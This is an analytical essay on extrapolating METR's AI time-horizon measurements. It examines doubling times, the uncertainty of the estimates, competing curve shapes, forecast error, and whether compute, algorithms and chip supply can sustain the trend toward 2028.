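The oldest model in the series, GPT-2, could do tasks that take a person about two seconds. The estimates for the three oldest models come from METR's original set of tasks, and those for later models come from Time Horizon 1.1, the larger set that METR released in January 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | not given |
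| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | not given |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | not given |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
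| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

Over the whole period, Time Horizon 1.1 gives the same seven-month doubling time as the original analysis of March 2025, but it gives much shorter ones for recent years:

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
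| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

A forecaster who reports only "METR's doubling time" could mean that task length grows by a factor of anywhere from under 4 to 17 a year. The fastest figure, for the period since 2024, is also the least certain. Time Horizon 1.1 covers 14 models, of which 11 set records, and fewer still date from 2024 or later. METR also gives no uncertainty interval for this figure.

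Changes to the tasks account for some of the difference between the two middle columns. METR removed 15 tasks, added 73 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models hadn't changed. Lower early points and higher later ones make the trend line steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth.

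METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says this is bound to happen when researchers update a set of tasks without rigid rules for selecting them. The new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old interval, but this is only limited reassurance, because the interval describes how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks were also in the old set.

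METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the two effects, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. With Inspect, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Over all the tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them. METR concluded that the software explained only a small part of the overall change in its estimates. Still, different software and random variation between runs can together shift a single model's time horizon by about a third.

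On 3 March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its regularization, the penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape when data are sparse. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 14.5 hours to about 12, a difference of roughly a quarter of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the recent pace. This matters little for a forecast to 2028, but the January 2026 values in the table predate the correction, so the last step in the series isn't an exact comparison.

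Gaps in coverage can also distort the trend line. METR doesn't test every major model, and in September 2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among those without an estimate. If an untested model is the first to reach some level, the chart doesn't show that level until METR tests a later model that also reaches it, so for a while progress looks slower than it was.

### How precise the estimates are

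To find a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model usually solves and tasks that it usually fails, and it is running out of the second kind. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to limit the estimate from above. The interval for its 50% point runs from 5 to 66 hours. That 13-fold range is 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. David Rein of METR commented, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could have been a statistical artifact.

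When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In practice, every set of tasks has a limit on the lengths it can measure reliably. Near that limit, the estimates become erratic and their upper bounds grow towards infinity, which a reader could easily mistake for very fast progress.

Adding longer tasks makes the estimates less uncertain. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. However, METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 tasks, and estimated the length of the other 26. Timing people on long tasks is expensive, as five people attempting a 40-hour task would need 200 hours of skilled work between them, and some would fail. The part of the scale that matters most for forecasts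 therefore depends mainly on judgements of how long tasks would take.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that errors in the human times affect the time horizons much more than their doubling time. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may come from a few people or from an estimate. Allowing for this uncertainty widens the intervals around the time horizons by 14%. If the times are all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people typically differ from one another, the time horizons are off by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis is a post on the forum LessWrong by a pseudonymous author who had AI write nearly all the code, so it deserves less weight than a reviewed paper.

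If every human time is too short by the same factor, though, every time horizon is too short by that factor as well. On a logarithmic scale, this moves the whole trend line down without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time. A forecaster can therefore trust METR's doubling time more than its estimates of the time horizons themselves.

The slope does change if the error grows with the length of the task. This could happen if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and the public data can't rule out. Suppose the recorded times are right for short tasks but half what they should be for long ones. Then the rise from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 was 7.5 doublings instead of 6.5, and the doubling time was about 13% shorter than it seemed. If the recorded times for long tasks are too high instead, the true doubling time is longer than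 it seemed.

However accurately a task is timed, its length depends on who does it. METR's professionals are new to each task, as a new employee or a freelancer would be. Someone who already knows the project would usually be faster, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for experts doing equivalent work in their own jobs. But METR averages only the successful attempts, and those who failed might have needed much longer. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, time horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Both corrections can be right, because a newcomer may need more time than METR recorded and an experienced employee may need less. For a forecast about replacing a company's own engineers, the experienced employee is the better comparison, and by that standard METR's time horizons are too long.

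The tasks are also self-contained, and a program can check the answers. Lee points out that tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people, their goals may change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, so the time horizon for ordinary work is probably shorter, even within software.

### Higher success rates

The 80% horizon suits forecasts about automation better than the 50% horizon, because an employer would rarely accept a 50% chance of success. However, it has weaker support. Although Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, The Decoder notes that its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models. The 80% horizon depends partly on results from tasks many times longer, because one logistic curve has to fit all the tasks. A model that begins to solve some very long tasks gets a shallower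 curve, which can lower its 80% horizon even if it does no worse on the short ones.

It is also more sensitive to faulty tasks. Suppose errors make 5% of tasks impossible to pass. On the curve for Claude Opus 4.5, the task length at which measured success falls to 50% would be about 16% too short, and the length at which it falls to 80% would be about 40% too short. Measured success could not reach 99% at any length.

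METR found similar trends at 50% and 80% success and expects the similarity to extend to higher success rates, but there is some sign that the gap between the two has since widened. GPT-4's 50% horizon was about 6 times its 80% horizon, a gap of about 2.5 doublings. In the first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio was about 14 (14.5 hours compared with 1 hour 3 minutes), or about 3.8 doublings. Some of this increase may be noise, because the 50% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is so uncertain. But a forecaster who assumes that 80% reliability always follows 50% after a fixed delay could expect it several months too early.

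METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 that far gives a task length of about 7 seconds, but the formula is far from the data at that point. To measure the 99% horizon, METR would need many more tasks, including very short ones, which are hard to design and to time people on. The result would also depend on a few failures. In 600 runs, a model with a true success rate of 99% fails 6 times on average, and a single broken task, run six times, would double that number. The time horizon therefore gives hardly any direct evidence about when AI will be reliable enough for jobs where one mistake in a hundred is too many.

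### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI R&D. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also say in the title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The new task set, TH2, addresses the ceiling problem. METR added tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that require judgement.

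Press reports put the new doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is between the two recent figures from Time Horizon 1.1 (131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024). Because the new set has much harder tasks, this result is some evidence against the suspicion that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 came from a shortage of hard tasks. It doesn't show that progress has sped up again, because the 89-day figure was already shorter.

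The figure's reliability depends on the lengths METR assigned to its longest tasks, which Newsroom America describes as estimated times. Only the newest models can do these tasks, so errors in their lengths affect only the recent end of the trend line. If the estimates are twice as long as people would need, the newest models are credited with one doubling too many, and the trend looks steeper than it is. Estimates that are too short would hide real growth. The harder tasks ensure that the best models still fail some, but they add to the older problem of long tasks without human timings.

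Reports of the update also show how easily doubling times get mixed up. Newsroom America writes that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months; four is close to the later estimate for the period since 2023. Someone who compared 3.6 months with four would conclude that the pace had barely changed since 2025. Compared with seven months, the pace has nearly doubled, but much of that increase comes from leaving out the slower early years.

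### Other kinds of work

All the results so far concern software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In July 2025, METR compared time horizons across other domains. It found similar exponential growth in many of them, but the longest time horizons were more than 100 times the shortest. Computer use (operating ordinary programs through the screen, as a person does) was far behind software. METR expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

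The similar growth rates suggest that rapid improvement isn't limited to programming, where AI companies have the most data and the strongest reasons to train their models. A forecaster can reasonably expect AI to become capable of other kinds of computer-based work too, with a delay.

The doubling formula converts a gap in time horizon between two domains into a delay. A 100-fold gap is 6.6 doublings. If the time horizons in both domains double every seven months, the lagging domain reaches any given time horizon almost four years after software. At 131 days per doubling, the delay is a little under two and a half years. These delays are much shorter than "100 times worse" might suggest, and they are one of the stronger arguments for expecting automation to spread from software to other office work within years rather than decades.

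However, the argument depends on the growth rates staying equal. Suppose software doubles every 4.3 months and another domain every 7. Over two years, software gains 5.6 doublings and the other domain 3.4, so the gap widens more than fourfold and the delay grows too. METR's comparison found similar but not identical growth rates, and even a modest difference adds up over several years. The comparison is also more than a year old, so the levels it reports are out of date, and computer use may since have caught up or fallen further behind.

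So the software time horizon is not a reliable measure of what AI can do in other jobs. If a model has a 12-hour horizon for software and its horizon for computer use is 100 times shorter, it can manage computer-use tasks of only about 7 minutes. An accountant's or an office manager's work may involve both kinds of task, and a long horizon on the first won't make up for a short horizon on the second. A forecast about such a job needs a horizon measured on the job's own tasks, or at least an explicit guess about how far that horizon is behind the one for software.

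METR says that an 8-hour time horizon, though as long as a working day, would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Its time horizons are closer to the work of a newcomer than to that of an established employee. They were also measured in a few technical fields, while most jobs involve dealing with other people and have goals that no program can score. Forecasting a date for general automation would require correcting for all three differences, and METR's numbers allow only a rough correction for the difference between fields and none for the other two.

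The time horizon is better suited to the narrower event that Clark forecasts, because METR chose its tasks to capture skills for research and software engineering, which make up much of the work at an AI company. For the coding part of AI R&D, the doubling time is probably the best single measure forecasters have of the pace of progress.

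## Fitting a curve and extending it

To turn a doubling time into a date, a forecaster must choose which years to fit, whether to use all models or only those that set records, whether to measure errors in hours or in logarithms of hours, which curve shape to assume, and how far to extend the curve. METR's series is a good test case because enough models have come out since the early forecasts to check some of these choices.

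### One projection, three doubling times

Suppose someone wants to know when the time horizon will reach one working month, or 167 hours. The starting point is Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February 2026 with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The target is 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings away. METR's three doubling times then give three dates:

| Period fitted | Doubling time | Date for 167 hours | Prediction for 3 September 2026 |
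|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | 62 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | 36 hours |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | February 2028 | 25 hours |

All three lines come from the same series, and their dates are 13 months apart. The last column can be checked against GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to roll out on 3 September 2026 and METR has since tested. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the model can finish tasks of about a work week, or roughly 40 hours. The middle line is closest to that figure.

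METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, so we can't conclude that the middle line forecast best. The 12 hours come from Time Horizon 1.1, and the work week comes from the harder set that Kinniment and colleagues used. METR couldn't have used the older set for both, because it considers that set's measurements above 16 hours unreliable. When METR previously changed its tasks, in January 2026, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and by 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 (METR, 2026). If the new tasks raised GPT-6 Astra's result by 55%, the comparable figure is 26 hours, which matches the slowest line. If they lowered it by the same factor, the figure is 62 hours, which matches the fastest.

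The starting point is even less certain. Lee gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which at 131 days per doubling becomes 15 to 200 hours in September. METR could make the check much more precise by running Claude Opus 4.6 on the new tasks, so that both results being compared are on the same scale.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives some support to the middle line. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days. This isn't fully independent evidence, because both measures rely heavily on coding tasks. Naam also thinks such charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real work.

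The main reason to fit only recent data is that the pace seems to have changed when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, so a line that starts in 2019 averages over two different periods. But few record-setters date from 2024 or later, and one or two unusual models can noticeably change the slope of a line fitted to so few points. Choosing the window by eye also biases the slope, because someone who starts the fit where the chart bends upwards in 2024 has picked the start that gives a steep line, and random variation produces similar bends in many series. It is safer to choose the start date for a reason outside the series, such as the release of the first reasoning model, or to report several windows, as METR does.

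Technical choices also change the slope of the line. METR (2026) reports that correcting its regularization mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less. Over a rise of 6.5 doublings, like the one from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, a 20% cut at the recent end removes a third of a doubling and lengthens the doubling time by about 5%, a small effect compared with that of the choice of window.

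### Record-setters or all models

METR fits its trend line only to models that set a new record. A line through all models would run lower, and its slope would depend partly on how many small, cheap models companies chose to release. The record-setting models are the right series for forecasting when the first system that can do a given task will appear.

Records tend to be slightly too high because a model sets a record partly through ability and partly through luck in the measurement. If measurements become noisier over time, as METR's did when models approached the limit of its tasks, this bias grows and makes the trend line a little too steep.

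Forecasters also have to decide whether to count models that companies have built but not released, as METR did in its assessment of Anthropic. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) that the public models alone are consistent with Claude Mythos being a single jump, with the same pace of progress before and after it. That explanation no longer fits once the unreleased models are included.

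A single jump shortens the wait for more distant targets by the same amount, while a faster pace shortens it by more the further away the target is. If a target is eight doublings away and each doubling takes four months, the wait is 32 months. A jump of two doublings shortens it to 24 months, and doubling the pace shortens it to 16 months.

### Errors in hours or in logarithms

In METR's original analysis, a levelling curve had its turning point far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted such a curve to METR's data on 15 record-setting models and found that the turning point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. Their curve is

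h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

where h is the time horizon, d the release date, σ the logistic function from the capability index, and γ the ceiling. The other two numbers set the steepness and the date of the turning point, after which the horizon keeps growing but gains less each month.

The disagreement probably comes from how each side measured errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted this curve to the horizon itself. GPT-2's horizon was about 2 seconds, so a curve that put it at 2 minutes would be wrong by a factor of 60, or almost six doublings, but by only about 2 minutes. A curve that put GPT-5's horizon at 139 minutes instead of 137 would also be wrong by 2 minutes. Minimizing squared errors in hours or minutes gives the two mistakes equal weight, so the curve can follow the last few models with almost no influence from the first five years of data.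 On a logarithmic scale, the early data get full weight, and they lie close to a straight line with no sign of levelling.

Measuring a curve's errors in hours is reasonable for estimating how many hours of work an AI system can take over. For forecasting growth over many doublings, it is better to measure them in logarithms of hours, because the curve then has to fit the whole record.

Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling, but it can be estimated because a logistic curve is at exactly half its ceiling at the turning point. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's estimates on the old tasks for two models from around that date: 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, from April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, from July. At the turning point on 6 June, the curve should therefore have been at about 1 hour 43 minutes, which implies a ceiling of about 3.4 hours. If the curve also passes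 through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of less than half a minute. METR had measured about 4 minutes, so the curve is too low by at least three doublings, though by only a few minutes.

Models passed the ceiling quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the last model in the paper's data, and METR first estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks. That estimate alone didn't refute the curve, because the low end of METR's interval was 1 hour 49 minutes, which is below the ceiling. But GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon is about twelve times the ceiling. Even if the ceiling is raised by 55%, as much as GPT-5's estimate rose with the new tasks of January 2026, the horizon is still more than seven times as long.

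This is less damaging to the paper than it sounds, because Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were rather than make a rigorous forecast of their own. They call continued exponential growth plausible and concede that their comparison of errors is unfair. The levelling curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but only the levelling curve had been fitted to minimize that error, and it has an extra parameter. All the curves were judged on the same data used to fit them. Their broader point still holds, because someone looking at the chart in early 2026 could draw a levelling curve that matched recent models very closely, and the data up to then couldn't rule out levelling in general.

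### Exponential growth from technologies that level off

Ge and colleagues' more lasting argument is that a trend might look exponential if overall capability is a product of several technologies, each of which improves quickly and then levels off. Larger models and more data drove progress at first, and training models to reason drove it once those gains slowed.

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each technology adds a steady slope to the line before its turning point and almost nothing after it. If three equally strong technologies level off one after another, the line's slope falls from 3 to 2 to 1 and then to zero. Growth from a fixed list of technologies therefore slows in steps. The growth rate stays constant only if a new technology arrives whenever an old one levels off, and anyone who extends an exponential trend is assuming that new ones will keep arriving.

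There is a reasonable case for betting that new methods will keep the trend going. They have arrived often enough to do so over the past decade, and METR's line has become steeper since 2024, whereas a fixed set of methods would have made it flatter. But past breakthroughs don't guarantee another, and Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the technology to judge whether one will come.

They also fitted a version with two components, in which the basic models reached their turning point in November 2024 and reasoning was due to reach its own on 6 June 2026. This forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off. Extending METR's seven-month doubling trend from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes gives about 7 hours for that month. If the basic models had nearly stopped improving by then, further gains in reasoning could at most double the total, so the ceiling should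 be below roughly 14 hours. GPT-6 Astra appears to be well above that, so this version has probably failed too, though the estimate is rough and the tasks have changed.

### Four shapes with the same fit

Using logarithms doesn't settle the shape of the curve either. A Bayesian reanalysis on LessWrong used METR's results on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, for models up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. It estimated task difficulty, model ability and how ability changed over time together, whereas METR works in two stages. It also allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

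The author fitted four curves: a straight line on the logarithmic scale, two that bend upwards (a quadratic and a power law), and one that levels off. All four fitted almost equally well. They scored within about 6 points of each other on a standard estimate of how well a model predicts data left out of the fit, and each had an average squared error of 0.067 in its predicted success probabilities.

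These paths give very different forecasts. The levelling path almost never reaches a horizon of one month. For a horizon of 125 years at 80% success, an equal mix of the two upward-bending paths gives an average date of about April 2031, and the straight line gives one about 1.7 years later. Uncertainty about the shape mattered more than uncertainty about the present level. Switching between two definitions of "80% success" changes today's estimated horizon by roughly a factor of ten, but it moved the date by only 0.9 years.

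A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the four shapes would fit the earlier years badly. He guessed that a straight line and a power law bending slightly upwards would fit the whole period best. The objection was sensible because a longer record should make it easier to tell shapes apart. The author then added the older models and found that the scores differed even less, by at most about 3 points. The older data contain a kink that no single smooth curve follows well. The author didn't test two straight lines joined at a break, which might well fit better than any of the four.

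So a forecaster can't read the shape off this series, and has to bring in a reason from outside it.

### Why growth might be faster than exponential

One such reason is the feedback loop. If AI systems do much of the research, each better model speeds up the development of the next, and the effect grows with each model. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez takes METR's assessment of Anthropic as a sign that this has begun. METR found that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and judged that AI's contribution explained most of the increase.

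If METR is right, this is strong evidence that the pace has increased, but weaker evidence that it keeps increasing. A single change of pace produces two straight lines with a bend between them. A faster-than-exponential curve keeps bending, and one year of data after the first bend is too little to show that.

The AI Futures Project has another argument for faster-than-exponential growth, which doesn't depend on feedback. Someone who can manage a one-year software project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require several. Later doublings could therefore be easier than earlier ones. Also, an AI system that could do every software task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such a system is possible, growth must become faster than exponential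 at some point before it exists.

That argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the bend starts, and a bend that starts in 2035 doesn't help with a forecast for 2028. An early curve of this kind was also too high. A commenter in the thread by tdo noted in 2025 that the faster-than-exponential line published with *AI 2027* reached 4 hours at 80% success by the end of that year. GPT-5 was then at 25 minutes, and METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November, was 27 minutes.

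### How errors grow with distance

The shape of the curve has little effect on forecasts for near targets, but the effect is large for distant ones. The table below again starts from 12 hours in February 2026, with a first doubling that takes 131 days. In one column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in another it takes 10% more.

| Target | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% longer |
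|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | April 2027 | June 2027 | August 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | January 2028 | September 2028 | October 2029 |
| 125 working years (250,000 hours) | November 2028 | March 2031 | August 2036 |

For a month-long task, the three shapes give dates within about four months of each other, and telling the shapes apart by then would take very precise measurements. For a 125-year task, the dates differ by almost eight years. The doubling times in the first column add up to ten times the first one, or 3.6 years, so that curve reaches infinity in September 2029, which the real series can't do. A forecaster who uses such a curve should say where it stops describing anything measurable.

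Even when the shape is right, errors grow with distance. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond measured how quickly in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), using historical costs for 53 technologies. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. They ran hindcasts, which are tests on past data using only what was known at the time. They went back to a past year, estimated the average change from a few preceding years, forecast the following years and compared the forecasts with what happened. They repeated this from many starting years. In the simplest version of the model, the typical error is

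typical error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead, m the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and K the size of a typical yearly shock. The τ under the root comes from shocks that pile up after the forecast. The τ²/m comes from getting the slope slightly wrong, a mistake that does more harm the further the line extends. The two are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data go back. With five yearly changes, the typical error is 1.1 K after one year, 1.7 K after two, 3.2 K after five and 5.5 K after ten. Farmer and Lafond also found that one year's shock tends to carry over into the next, which makes errors larger than this formula gives. Once they allowed for that, the model described the hindcast errors well.

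The formula helps with choosing a window. Suppose a typical shock to the time horizon is one doubling a year, which is only a guess. A two-year forecast then has a typical error of 2 doublings if it is fitted to two years of data, and 1.6 if it is fitted to seven, so the short window adds 0.4 doublings of error. But the growth rates implied by METR's doubling times since 2024 and since 2019 differ by about 2.2 doublings a year, or 4.5 over two years. The long window is better if that difference is mostly noise, but its forecast will be much further off than the short window's if the pace really changed in 2024.

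Farmer and Lafond's result doesn't apply directly to AI. Their series measure the cost of a technology in money, while METR's scale has shifted with each new set of tasks. Their formula also assumes that the underlying rate of change stays constant, which is disputed for AI. The error it predicts is best treated as a lower limit on the error of an AI forecast.

### A procedure for extending a trend

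These problems don't make extrapolation useless, but they do rule out publishing one line and one date. A better procedure is:

1. Write down the target and the date of interest before fitting anything.
2. Take all the data from one edition of the tasks or index, and say whether unreleased models are included.
3. Fit several shapes to the logarithms: a straight line, a line with one break, a curve that bends upwards and one that levels off.
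4. Repeat each fit with different starting years.
5. Hold back the latest 6 to 12 months of data, predict them from the rest, and compare.
6. Publish the whole spread of results, with the reasons for preferring some over others.

A small version of the fifth step is possible with METR's January 2026 figures. Imagine a forecaster in August 2025, just after the release of GPT-5, who wants to predict the horizon of the best model on 5 February 2026:

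| Line extended from GPT-5 | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Same gain in minutes per day as from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 | 6.4 hours |
| Same doubling time as from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (148 days) | 8.4 hours |
| Same doubling time as from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 (89 days) | 14.6 hours |

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 turned out to be about 12 hours, between the predictions of the two exponential lines. But METR's wide interval for that model contains all three predictions, so half a year of held-back data can't rule out even the non-exponential line. The September result for GPT-6 Astra makes that line look much worse, because the line reaches only about 10 hours by then.

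For the sixth step, a forecaster can extend the trend to 31 December 2028, the deadline in Clark's forecast, using the three doubling times from the worked projection. A doubling time of 196.5 days gives a time horizon of about 500 hours, or three working months. At 131 days it is about 3,300 hours, or 20 working months, and at 89 days it is about 46,000 hours, or 23 working years. The highest figure is about 90 times the lowest, and this range does not allow for the curve levelling off or bending upwards. A forecaster who prefers one of these figures needs evidence about what has been driving the trend.

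## Checking whether the causes of the trend will last

A trend line can be extended only for as long as the causes of the growth last. For AI, the main causes are the computing power ("compute") used to train models and to run them, better algorithms, training data, money, chips, electricity and researchers. Most of these have grown exponentially for years. Someone who extends METR's doubling time to the end of 2028 assumes that they will all keep growing at the same pace, or that faster growth in some will make up for slower growth in others.

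### How fast the drivers have grown

The main example of this check is Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025. Epoch AI assumed that training compute would keep growing at its recent pace, estimated the investment, data, hardware and energy this would require, and looked for possible obstacles. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects newer estimates of several drivers of the trend. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* tracks the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini.

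| Driver | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training the largest models | 4 to 5 times | Epoch AI |
| Compute that models use in AI research | no public data | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 to 10 times | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Training data | 2.7 times | Epoch AI |
| Company revenue | 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 in 2025, 8 in 2026 (annualized) | Todd |
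| Installed AI chips | 2.3 times (projection), 3.3 times (newer estimate) | Epoch AI; Cunningham and colleagues |
| Electricity for frontier AI | 2.1 times | Epoch AI |
| Staff of leading AI companies | 2 to 3 times | Cunningham and colleagues |

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a given result takes. When it triples, a company can train an equally capable model with a third of the compute.

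Epoch AI found no compelling reason for growth in training compute to stop before 2030. It projects that the largest models that year will take about 1,000 times as much compute to train as the leading models of 2025. The chips to train one would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of American GDP, and would need gigawatts of electricity. Human-written text may run short, but companies can use compute to generate training data for reasoning models. Epoch AI thinks that if growth departs from the trend, the most likely causes are a change in investors' mood or in regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, or the automation of AI research, which would speed growth up.

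The argument that the trend will last is partly circular, because it assumes that investment will keep improving AI and that these improvements will keep attracting investment. The industry may well work this way, but the same feedback could also slow progress. After a disappointing generation of models, investors could hold back money, and the next generation would then disappoint them even more.

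Training compute also can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. According to Epoch AI, one frontier training run occupies about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity. If training compute grows 4.5 times a year and capacity grows 2.3 times, that share nearly doubles every year and reaches 100% after about five and a half years. If capacity grows 3.3 times a year, as a newer estimate suggests, it takes about twelve years. A single company would run short sooner because it controls only some of the chips, though it can also let training runs last longer. Either way, the supply of chips seems sufficient for the trend to continue until the end of 2028.

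Spending and power in 2026 are consistent with Epoch AI's projections. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77% from 2025. That money pays for far more than one training cluster, but it shows that the industry can raise money on the necessary scale. Spending growth of 77% a year can't by itself make training compute grow 4 to 5 times a year, so the rest has to come from cheaper computing, longer training runs and a larger share of chips for the biggest models. Epoch AI's ranking of September 2026 lists Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts, which is already close to the gigawatt scale that Epoch AI expected the largest models of 2030 to need.

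### What slower compute would do to the trend

Compute and algorithms multiply each other. If training compute grows 5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 3 times, effective compute grows 15 times. If compute growth then drops to 2 times a year, effective compute still grows 6 times. Suppose capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. The new pace, as a share of the old one, is

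log 6 ÷ log 15 = 0.66

If compute growth drops from 5 times to 2 times, capability still improves at about two-thirds of its former pace. A time horizon that doubled every 131 days would then double about every 198 days, which is almost exactly METR's average since 2019. In the earlier projection from February 2026, the horizon at the end of 2028 was about 3,300 hours with the faster doubling time and 500 hours with the slower one, so the slowdown matters a great deal if it starts early.

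The assumption about logarithms has some support. Drawing on Epoch AI's work, Cunningham and colleagues say that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). At that rate, 15-fold annual growth in effective compute would add about 18 points a year, roughly in line with the 14 that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024.

The other assumption, that algorithms would keep improving threefold a year with less compute, is harder to defend. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. They also cite work by Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms for the initial training of models improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. Some algorithmic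 gains might therefore never appear without larger training runs. If algorithmic growth also fell to a factor of 2 a year, effective compute would grow by a factor of 4 a year and capability would improve at about half its old pace.

If algorithmic efficiency has instead been growing tenfold a year, the highest estimate in the table, progress would continue at about three-quarters of its old pace even if compute growth fell from fivefold to twofold a year. Forecasters who disagree about how much a compute shortage would matter may be disagreeing about how much algorithms have contributed so far, which nobody outside the companies can measure well.

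### How likely a slowdown is

The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. The simplest argument for a slowdown is that training clusters would become too expensive. If the largest cluster costs 1% of American GDP in 2030 and its cost triples every year after that, it would cost 27% of GDP by 2033. No investor could pay for that unless AI had made the economy much larger by then.

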